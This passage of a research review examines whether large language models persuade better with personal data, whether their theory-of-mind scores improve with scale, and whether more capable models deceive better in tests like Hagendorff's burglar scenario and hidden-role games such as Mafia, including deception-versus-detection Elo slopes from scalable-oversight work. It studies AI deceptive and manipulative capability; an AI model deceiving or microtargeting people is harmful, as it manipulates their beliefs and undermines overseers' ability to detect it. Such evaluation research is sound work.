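Single messages remove this problem, because the model can't learn anything from the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 American adults as they took a survey. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, seven demographic (such as age, religion and occupation) and three political.

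The computer then assigned each person to one of four groups. Most read a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. A smaller group read a message tailored to false attributes, another read a generic message, and a control group read nothing. GPT-4 had instructions to suit its arguments, tone and style to the person without revealing that it knew anything about them. For the generic message, it had instructions to be as persuasive as possible to anyone.

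The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.226). On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly better, moving opinion by 11.94 points against 7.29 for the tailored one. The generic message also did better on support for NATO. The tailored message did better on digital privacy, but not reliably. Each extra attribute used for tailoring added a statistically insignificant 0.13 points, and messages tailored to nine attributes did no better than messages tailored to one.

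Messages tailored to false attributes did worst, at 3.12 points, and were reliably less persuasive than the generic ones. So GPT-4 did change its arguments in ways that mattered to readers, but tailoring them to true attributes didn't make them more persuasive than a good general argument.

### The GPT-4 debates and their correction

The best-known evidence for a large gain comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They paired 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute typed debate. The computer assigned each person a side on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the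 debate.

The team compared the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent against those in debates between two humans without personal data. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the data raised them by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 that has personal data with a human who doesn't, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 ÷ 1.219) gives about 1.49, an increase in the odds of roughly 49%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues disclosed a calculation error in *Author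 Correction*. The correct interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), and they now write that the comparison can't conclusively establish an advantage from personalization.

The corrected result is compatible with a large gain or none. A standard formula converts odds into standard deviations by multiplying their natural logarithm by √3/π, or about 0.55. This gives a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. Assuming the British participants' answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the 0.43-point gain there would be about 0.02 standard deviations. That falls just inside the interval, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. The British experiment is far more precise, since the other had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4.

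We might also expect personal data to help more in these debates because GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it could make very few points. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and each listener would respond to only one of them. A model with room for one argument gains a lot from knowing which to choose, while a model that makes 25 claims will probably include the right one anyway. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data helped by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose, because its writing style hardly differed with and without the data. If so, packing a conversation with facts partly substitutes for targeting the listener, and the models that make the most claims have the least to gain from a profile.

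A later experiment also gives reason to doubt a large gain. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used the 81.2% figure to set their sample size and recruited 835 people. They chose ten of the questions on which opinions had moved most in the GPT-4 debates. Personalized texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). All the model-written texts were personalized, so the experiment can't show whether the personal data helped or hurt.

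### Advertisements that match a personality

Research on personality has produced more favourable results. Matz and colleagues ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In one, they asked GPT-3 to write two iPhone advertisements, one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone reserved and quiet. The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the first advertisement. Across the studies, which also covered political appeals and health messages, 30 of 33 tests gave results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

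Most of these tests asked people how persuasive they found a text. In a preregistered study in which each person saw only one version of an advertisement, people rated the matching version higher but weren't reliably willing to pay more. Most tests also compared a matching text with a mismatched one, so the matching text could have scored higher because the other was off-putting, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge.

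Their last study avoided this by using a generic advertisement for comparison. ChatGPT wrote a personal advertisement for each of 297 people, based on whichever of three traits was most extreme in that person's earlier test results. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personal version first gave it ratings 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $117 more, on a slider that went up to $2,000. For Nike sneakers, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

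Simchon and colleagues tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when their style matches the reader's openness to experience. Participants in Britain rated how persuasive they found ten advertisements. In two studies with real Facebook advertisements, they gave lower ratings the further an advertisement's style was from their level of openness. The team also had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements to suit people high or low in openness. The matching effect was not quite significant for GPT-3. It was significant for ChatGPT, but less than half as large as for the original advertisements.

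The team estimated that matching political advertisements to people's personalities would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of the scale, which is a much weaker effect than changing a vote. Knowing that they are being targeted may not protect people much. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political advertisements and found that the advertisements were still more persuasive.

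### Why the results differ

| Study | What the system knew | Compared with | Gain from personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Same conversation without the data | +0.43pp in opinion |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic or political facts | Generic persuasive message | −1.37pp in opinion (not reliable) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic or political facts | GPT-4 without the data | +48.7% in the odds of agreement (not reliable) |
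| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | +0.43 points out of 7 in ratings for Rome; not reliable for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT study | High or low openness | Less well-matched advertisement | Small rise in ratings |

There is clearer evidence that tailoring a text improves people's ratings of it than that it changes their opinions. In one experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found that readers of tailored messages were 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would best persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, but the tailored messages did not change opinions more than the generic ones did. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in studies of chatbots that ask for charitable donations. Changing the chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and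 empathy but did not consistently affect how much people gave.

Personalization also has more room to help when the generic text it is compared with is bland. For their generic text, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and use its best arguments on anyone. Matz and colleagues' generic prompt was "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker".

The type of data is the most disputed explanation. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, argued in a published letter that demographic facts are too crude and that psychological traits would have worked better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, countered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but usually don't have personality scores. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*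 calls it premature to conclude that psychological data works better, because the studies differ in many other ways. The British experiments also weaken the case for richer data, because a person's own explanation of their view added less than a point, even though it is probably more useful to a persuader than a personality score.

Studies of actual donations have also had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. The paper's explanation is that its human writers wrote for their own demographic group in the successful study and for several groups in the other, so the gain may be weak evidence about language models. Falsely personalized appeals did worse in both studies, as they had in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. Using wrong information about someone may therefore be less persuasive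 than using none.

### Inferring traits from text

The effect of wrong information matters because a real persuader often has to guess what someone is like. Programs can guess quite well from online behaviour. Simchon and colleagues cite a finding that a program can judge someone's personality from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouse can. Salvi and colleagues cite work in which programs inferred personal attributes from Reddit posts, messages and status updates. Language models can make some of these guesses without a separate program trained for the purpose.

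In none of the persuasion experiments above did the persuader infer a person's traits and then use them to change that person's mind. Participants supplied their own demographics and took personality tests. Inferred traits would contain more errors, which would shrink the benefit. For example, if an inferred score correlates at 0.4 with a person's real score, a matching effect that is linear in the trait shrinks to about 40% of its size. These experiments are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what a persuader would gain by inferring the same traits.

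Inference could still be useful if it gives a persuader personal facts that a questionnaire or demographic profile would miss, such as a recent illness or a grudge against a local politician. The experiments don't show how much these facts would help.

### Does the gain grow with capability?

The simplest version of the multiplier idea is that personal data raises every model's persuasive effect by the same percentage. At 5%, a weak model that moves opinion by 6 points would gain 0.3 points, and a strong one that moves it by 12 would gain 0.6. Data would then widen the gap between models, but by too little for the British experiments to detect. In a stronger version, the percentage also rises with capability, because a better model understands people better. A model that moved opinion by 12 points and gained 25% from personal data would gain 3 points, which would matter a great deal.

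The British results count against the stronger form, at least for models up to early 2025. The first experiment included models with as few as half a billion parameters, while the third tested only leading commercial models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The gain from personal data was about the same in both. The comparison is imperfect because the first experiment put the data in the prompt and the third gave it to the reward model.

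Newer models also appear to tailor text better. When Simchon and colleagues used an algorithm to score the rewritten advertisements for their appeal to open-minded people, the two versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations for GPT-3 but by 0.51 for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT prompt had an extra instruction, which may explain part of the improvement. Matz and colleagues found that when they gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person. A more capable model might not have this limit. *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models from five families changed their wording to suit a reader's personality, but it did not measure the effect on readers.

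Better tailoring raises persuasion only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts give three possible reasons why their tailored messages failed. GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or it may have reduced each group to a stereotype, such as the typical Democrat. A more capable model could avoid both errors. The third possibility is that the most persuasive arguments work on almost everyone, as much earlier research on political messages suggests, in which case even perfect knowledge of the listener would add little.

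*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that personal data gives a persuader more options. Having the data should never hurt a perfect persuader, which could always ignore it. GPT-4's tailored messages did worse than its generic ones on two issues, so at least part of the problem was that it used the data poorly. A more capable model could avoid that loss, but this would only make its tailored messages as persuasive as good generic ones. For tailored messages to do better than that, people would have to differ in what persuades them.

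A direct test would give the same profiles to models of very different capability and compare each model with and without them. The available evidence falls well short of this. Only one of the twelve results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* involves personalization, and it comes from the GPT-4 debates. Dalmiere and colleagues published their experiment in 2026 but still used GPT-4 and versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

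The profiles in these experiments were also brief, and each persuasion attempt lasted one message or one conversation. A chatbot that someone has used for months could have a record of their health, family and money worries, and of which past arguments changed their mind. The record of past arguments might help more than any profile, because it is direct evidence of what works on that person. But repeated conversations would also give the chatbot more chances to present facts and renew an effect that would otherwise fade. An experiment on long-term use would therefore need a comparison group that talks with the same model just as often, but with its memory wiped after each conversation.

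## Does the ability to track other people's beliefs improve with scale?

GPT-4's tailored messages may have failed partly because it misjudged what particular groups of people believe. Better theory of mind would help a model judge those beliefs correctly and lie more effectively, so if theory of mind improves as models grow, it could raise both persuasive and deceptive skill.

Larger models get higher average scores on tests of theory of mind. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because larger models improve a great deal on some versions of the tests and get worse on others.

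### The false-belief test

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives this example of a test story. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves the wine into the fridge to cool it. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The model has to complete the last sentence, "David thinks the wine is in the". The right answer is the garage, because David didn't see Marta move the wine.

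Now suppose Marta wants to keep the wine for herself. She has to work out that David will look in the garage first, that he will find the wine if he goes back to the fridge for another drink, and that he might stop looking if she tells him a neighbour borrowed it. Each step depends on what David knows, which differs from what she knows. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who ran an early version of the test with children in 1983, included the phrase "young children's understanding of deception" in their paper's title.

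In one test of belief tracking, children hear a story in which a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is away. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. It adds that people's scores on such tests correlate with real social abilities, including detecting lies. This may not be true of models, which could learn to pass in a way that no child would. The test also covers only part of deception, because a deceiver has to change someone's belief as well as identify it.

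A model could answer every story of this kind correctly by always naming the place where the object started. Careful tests therefore include true-belief versions, in which David sees Marta move the wine and the right answer is the fridge. Trott's group wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each, or 192 passages. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, which place is named first, which is named last, and whether the final sentence describes what the character thinks or what he does ("David goes to get the wine from the"). Of 613 people who each completed one passage, 82.7% answered correctly.

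### The early dispute

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski released a paper suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. The version published in 2024 compared 11 models, including GPT-4, on two kinds of false-belief task. One kind was like the wine story. In the other, a character sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Kosinski concluded that either the models had acquired theory of mind without anyone training them for it, or the classic tests don't measure it.

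Tomer Ullman of Harvard, one of the three researchers behind that review, had objected to the first version in 2023. He made small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent so that the character could see inside, and GPT-3 failed tasks it had previously passed. A year later James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests and found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection.

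These results are compatible, since a model can do well on the standard stories and badly on altered ones. Hu and colleagues add that companies can use new test items to update their models, which would raise the scores even if the models still used the same method to answer. They also note that altered stories can be so tricky that they test general reasoning more than theory of mind.

The early studies could not show whether the ability improves with scale either. According to Hu and colleagues, larger models tended to do better across these studies, but so did models with more fine-tuning and models given a few worked examples first. The best models were also closed, so outsiders didn't know their size.

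### Seventeen models and 192 passages

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn avoided this problem by testing 17 open models from six families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the 192 passages from Trott's group and checked that they did not appear in the published training data of the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models. For each passage, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places, such as "garage" and "fridge", and counted the more probable place as its answer.

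A regression showed that each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.07). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A model that gets 50% right therefore has log-odds of 0. Ten billion more parameters would add 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and converting back gives:

e^0.5 ÷ (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62

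The larger model would get about 62% right, with an interval of 60% to 67%. For a model that already gets 90% right, the same increase of 10 billion parameters would raise the score only to about 94%.

The 0.05 figure doesn't apply to all the passages, however. Larger models did much better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones. A single coefficient in a regression like this usually describes a baseline case, which here seems to be false-belief passages that end with "thinks". That would explain why the figure is positive even though larger models did worse on half of the test.

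The split is easiest to see in OLMo 2, a family that comes in four sizes. These are the percentages of correct answers at the end of pre-training, with a simple average added in the last row:

| Passage and final sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
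| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

High scores on false-belief passages alone don't show that a model has mastered the task. On the passages that use "thinks", which are close to the classic test, scores climb from 29% to 98% for the largest model. But the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 94% of these right, got only 19% right when the character had watched the move. It named the original place most of the time, whether or not the character knew about the change.

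The average row is a better measure of belief tracking. There are only two possible answers, and the right one depends on whether the character saw the move, so a model that ignored this would average exactly 50%, whichever place it preferred. The rise from 52% to 73% therefore means that larger OLMo 2 models took more account of what the character had seen. Their bias towards false beliefs also grew, so their scores on the classic version rose much faster than their ability to track beliefs.

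### The word "thinks"

In false-belief passages, replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.11, enough to take a model from 75% correct to about 50%. The same change helped on true-belief passages.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn explain this by how people use the verb "think". A speaker who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doesn't know whether Bo went, or knows that he didn't. A speaker who is sure that he went would more likely say "Alex knows". A model trained on a lot of such text may learn to treat whatever follows "thinks" as false, and so name the place where the wine isn't.

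They tested this by changing the model's internal activity directly. They gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with ordinary post-training, pairs of passages that differed only in the final sentence. For each pair, they recorded the activity in the network's middle layers at the last token and subtracted one record from the other. The result was a direction in the network's activity, which they called a "think" vector. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model processed other passages. For each story they tested, they computed the vector from the other 11, so it couldn't carry the answer to that story.

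Adding the vector to passages that ended with "goes to get" made the model do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as if the passages had contained "thinks". Subtracting it from passages that contained "thinks" had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the verb affects its answers, and that the verb doesn't merely appear in passages that happen to be easier or harder. But the experiment covered one model, and all the passages used the same two kinds of final sentence. Other verbs, such as "believes" or "assumes", might behave differently.

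Post-training changed the size of the bias. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions made false-belief passages with "goes to get" somewhat easier. Training to reason before answering raised scores overall but made those passages harder and lowered scores on true beliefs.

### What text alone can teach

Trott and colleagues used the same passages to study how much of human theory of mind could come from exposure to language. Base language models are useful for this because they have learned only from text. The team tested 41 open models from five families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

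Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy across the models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that a model could get by ignoring the character. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, below the 82.7% that humans scored.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Once the team accounted for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a reliable difference. At that rate, going from the average model's score to the human one would take more than three tenfold increases. Even this could be optimistic, because the best of seven larger models the team also tried, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored 73.4%. Rankings of individual models are less reliable than the trend. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion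 one in this study but trailed it on average in the other, which calculated the probabilities slightly differently.

Like the models, people were more likely to name the original place after "thinks" than after an action, and the size of their bias was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Reading text is therefore enough, in principle, to produce a human-sized bias. But people responded far more than any model to whether the character had seen the move. The models had processed vastly more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, so the gap is hard to attribute to a lack of reading. Trott and colleagues mention physical experience, social interaction and innate abilities as possible reasons, but the study can't distinguish between them.

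Some models might still match human performance despite this gap. The study left out the leading closed models, which the team thinks could well do better. Its main method also only compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the next word, so the models had no chance to work through the story first.

### Models that reason before answering

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models that do get this chance. They gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini a set of psychological tests on which most models in 2023 had done worse than children aged seven to ten. The new models got almost everything right, including questions about what one character believes that another believes.

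The team also wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations, so that the models couldn't rely on having seen the originals in training. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off completely. Across the 14 altered questions, it averaged 71% of the available marks with reasoning and 50% without. Reasoning helped it deal with misleading details, such as a label that the character had written himself and knew was wrong.

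No model reliably solved stories altered so that the container was transparent or the object sat in plain view on a piece of furniture. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should notice the flower as soon as he comes back. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and in its written reasoning it described the story as a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues argue that people solve such stories by picturing the room, while models have to work out the scene from words.

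de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning that they find the right answer more reliably, without giving them a new kind of social ability. They base this partly on earlier work suggesting that reasoning training mostly helps a model reach solutions that it could already find without the training. Their own evidence is limited. The altered test has only 14 questions, and Claude with its reasoning switched off is still a heavily post-trained model, so the comparison doesn't show what the underlying base model could do.

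They also reanalysed benchmark results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected in 2025, and some of these fit poorly with the idea of greater robustness. On a reworded set of false-belief stories, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5% of false beliefs and 65.5% of true ones right when set to reason briefly. When set to reason at length, it got 99.5% of the false beliefs right but only 28.5% of the true ones, so its average stayed at 64%. OpenAI's larger o1 improved from 67.8% to 73.0% with more reasoning, but even then it got only 49% of the true beliefs right, compared with 97% of the false ones.

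Results on FANToM, another benchmark in the same collection, support the robustness view better. FANToM uses conversations in which some characters miss part of what is said, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. On this measure, o1 scored 37.9% at its highest setting and GPT-4o scored 11.1%, although o3-mini never scored above 1.9%.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

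In all of these tests, a model has to say what somebody believes or will do. A persuader or a liar also has to act on the answer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behaviour. In people, the two usually go together, so psychologists rarely need to test them separately.

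The team tested models with 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always played the same move. If the partner always plays rock, a player who notices should start playing paper. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The team measured regret, the gap between the best possible score and the model's score, averaged over the rounds. A random player would have a regret of about 1.

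LLaMA-2 70B predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet it played almost at random, with a regret of 0.97. If it had played the winning response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A simple program that keeps a record of moves and results had a regret of 0.08.

Size made little difference within this family. The base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters predicted 95.6%, 96.7% and 96.8% of moves and had regrets of 0.97, 1.02 and 0.97. The versions with ordinary post-training had slightly lower regret as they grew (0.90, 0.89 and 0.86), but those differences are well within the margins of error.

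Perhaps the models didn't use their predictions because the predictions weren't in the prompt. To test this, the team gave Llama 3 70B, a newer model, its partner's actual next move along with the scoring rules. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program. Regret fell to 0.15 when the team told the model to maximise its score, and to 0.10 when they then removed the scoring rules. The second drop suggests that the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt full of past moves and numbers.

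In some cases, reasoning training reversed the pattern, and models adapted to their partner better than they predicted its moves. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's outputs had a regret of 0.07 against the fixed partner, as good as the simple program, but predicted only 63.7% of the partner's moves. Against a partner whose moves depended on the model's earlier moves, its regret rose to 0.91. It also did very badly against such a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate with or betray the other, though it did well in a game about coordinating choices.

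Riemer and colleagues argue that current theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only prediction. That general claim seems too strong, since their games also test arithmetic and memory over a long prompt, and a program that merely records results plays them well without representing anybody's mind. They accept that further training would easily fix the models' play in these games, but reply that companies don't retrain a chatbot for each user, so it has to adapt within the conversation. Their results do show that a high prediction score isn't enough to tell whether a model will make good use of what it knows about someone.

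Tracking beliefs matters less for some kinds of persuasion than for others. A model needs only a rough idea of its listener to change opinions by supplying dozens of facts, but it has to use its knowledge of the other person throughout a conversation to keep a lie consistent with everything they have seen.

### Training small models to pass

If theory-of-mind scores depended mainly on scale, small models should stay weak even after training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on only 3,200 examples. With supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce the correct answers. In separate reinforcement learning runs, they wrote out their reasoning and an answer, and an automatic check rewarded them for the right format and a correct answer but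 didn't assess the reasoning.

The hardest test used fourth-order questions, which ask what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. The training examples went only up to the third order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Parameters | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
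| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |

Before training, a model with 14 times as many parameters scored only 5 points higher. Training on a few thousand examples raised the smallest model's score by more than 60 points, well past GPT-4o's 46.2%. Reinforcement learning barely changed the models' scores on 1,319 school maths problems, so the gain didn't come from a general improvement.

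The smaller models reached these scores with hardly any reasoning. On a related set of questions, reinforcement learning made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies 88% shorter and raised its accuracy from 41% to 79%. The smallest two models often repeated the final answer where their reasoning should have been. A 7-billion-parameter version kept track of which character knew what. When the team gave the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning to GPT-4o mini with the conclusion removed, GPT-4o mini answered more accurately than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Scale may therefore affect how a model solves these problems even when the scores are similar.

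Lu and colleagues suspect that the small models learned rules that fit the way the test stories are built. A computer script generated both the fourth-order questions and much of the training material, so the two share a structure. Some of the skill carried over to ToMi, a separate set of stories that the team didn't use for training, where supervised fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score from 29% to 78%. But on another benchmark, the same model's gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 33 points to 18 when the stories had extra detail and read more like natural prose.

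### From test scores to social skill

Hu and colleagues compare false-belief tests to the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's or a child's forehead and sees whether they touch it when looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be useful for children, who have no such rule built in. Similarly, a model can match people's answers on false-belief stories without working them out as people do.

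A model doesn't need to think like a person to persuade or deceive, as long as its method works on real listeners. But the method determines which new situations the model can handle. The rule "name the place where the object started" gives perfect scores on the classic test but fails when the other person has seen the object move. A model that relied on this rule to deceive people would keep telling them lies they already knew were false.

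The rise in average accuracy on the balanced passages is the best evidence that scale improves belief tracking itself, and it is much smaller than the rise on the classic test. The evidence comes mostly from open models answering questions about short stories. It doesn't show how much better a larger model would be at inferring a real person's beliefs from what they say, or at using that knowledge while the person asks questions and grows suspicious. Hidden-role games, in which players must mislead opponents who are trying to catch them, come closer to testing this.

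## Do more capable models deceive better in games and experiments?

In a hidden-role game, a player must keep up a lie while opponents ask questions about it, and the vote at the end shows whether the lie worked. Researchers used simpler written tests before they turned to these games.

In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), Thilo Hagendorff gave models short scenarios in which they could reach a goal only by making someone believe something false. Keller and Eisenmann describe a scenario in which a burglar asks where to find an expensive item, and the model can protect it by naming the wrong room. Some of the larger models, including GPT-4, could deceive in this way.

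A test like this measures whether a model can work out which statement would mislead someone, so it closely resembles the false-belief tests. The burglar never doubts the answer or asks a follow-up question, so a model can pass without being a convincing liar.

Hoodwinked, a text game that Aidan O'Gara released in 2023, added opponents who can reply. The players look for a key to get out of a house while one of them secretly tries to kill the others. After a killing, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to throw out. GPT-4 did better as the killer than smaller models. Comparing a few models can show that a stronger one wins more often, but measuring how deceptive skill changes with capability takes many models and a common scale for their results.

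### Elo ratings

The usual scale is the Elo rating, which comes from chess and has this formula:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, 10^0 is 1, and each player wins half the time. A player who is 400 points ahead wins 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91% of the time. The numbers 10 and 400 are long-standing chess conventions. Only the gap between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the win rates.

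Researchers rate models by having them play each other many times and finding the ratings that best predict how often each one wins. In a game between deceivers and detectors, each model can have a separate rating for each role. The deception rating measures how well a model did against the detectors it played, and does not directly measure how well it would do against people.

### One mafioso against five villagers

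*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used this method to relate deception to general capability. One of its games was the party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf, in which one player is secretly a mafioso and the other five are villagers. At night the mafioso eliminates a villager, and by day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the mafioso, and the mafioso wins once only one villager is left.

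The team rated each model separately as mafioso and as villager, then compared both ratings with the model's general Elo. Both rose roughly linearly with Elo, so more capable models were better at both deceiving and detecting deception. Detection improved more steeply with Elo than deception did.

The general Elo came from people's preference votes on the website Chatbot Arena, so style is hard to separate from capability, as in persuasion studies. A model that people find pleasant might also sound innocent in a game of Mafia, so some of the rise in deceptive skill might come from style.

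### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues don't expect a straight line to hold at every level of capability. They propose a curve with three parts, where *g* is a model's general Elo:

- Below some level g₁, skill at the game stays at a floor. A toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly cleverer toddler does too.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises in a straight line. The slope is the number of game points a model gains for each general point.
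- Above g₂, skill stays at a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are.

The slope equals (ceiling − floor) ÷ (g₂ − g₁). A slope of 1 means game skill rises as fast as general Elo, and a slope of 0 means game skill does not change with general Elo.

The team tested the curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1 can always win by going on to say 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does. The team had models write programs to play the game and ran the programs against each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among the middle ones, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve.

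The roughly straight lines in Mafia don't show where deception stops improving, but the rules suggest one possible limit. Suppose the mafioso blends in so well that every vote falls on a random player, and that the first night comes before the first vote. The villagers then have a one-in-five chance of catching the mafioso in the first vote and a one-in-three chance in the second, so the mafioso wins 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53% of games. To win more often, the mafioso would have to turn suspicion on innocent players.

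### Why deceivers can improve and still win less

An invented example shows how the two slopes combine. Suppose a mafioso and the villagers each win half of their games, and the deceiver's slope is 0.5. A new model with 200 more general points takes over the mafioso's role and gains 0.5 × 200 = 100 game points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.64

The mafioso now wins 64% of the time. Next, suppose that the villagers also move to the new model, and that the slope for detection is 0.8. They gain 160 game points, which puts the mafioso 60 points behind:

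1 ÷ (1 + 10^(60 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.41

The mafioso's win rate drops to about 41%, although it is as good at deceiving as when it won 64% of games. If every player used the latest model, faster gains in detection than in deception would make deception less successful over time. People don't get better at spotting lies with each model release, so the 64% case is closer to what would happen with human listeners. That assumes that skill at fooling models carries over to fooling people, which these games don't test.

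The gap between the slopes might also depend on the set-up. All five villagers seem to have used the same model, so a more capable model improved five votes at once. Engels and colleagues tested only this arrangement and say that adding mafiosos or mixing models of different ability could change the result.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) cites an earlier study of Among Us, another hidden-role game, that found the opposite gap. Reasoning models in that study were often good at deceiving but lagged at detecting deception. Whether capability improves deception or detection more may therefore depend on the game and the kind of model.

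### A flat line in debates

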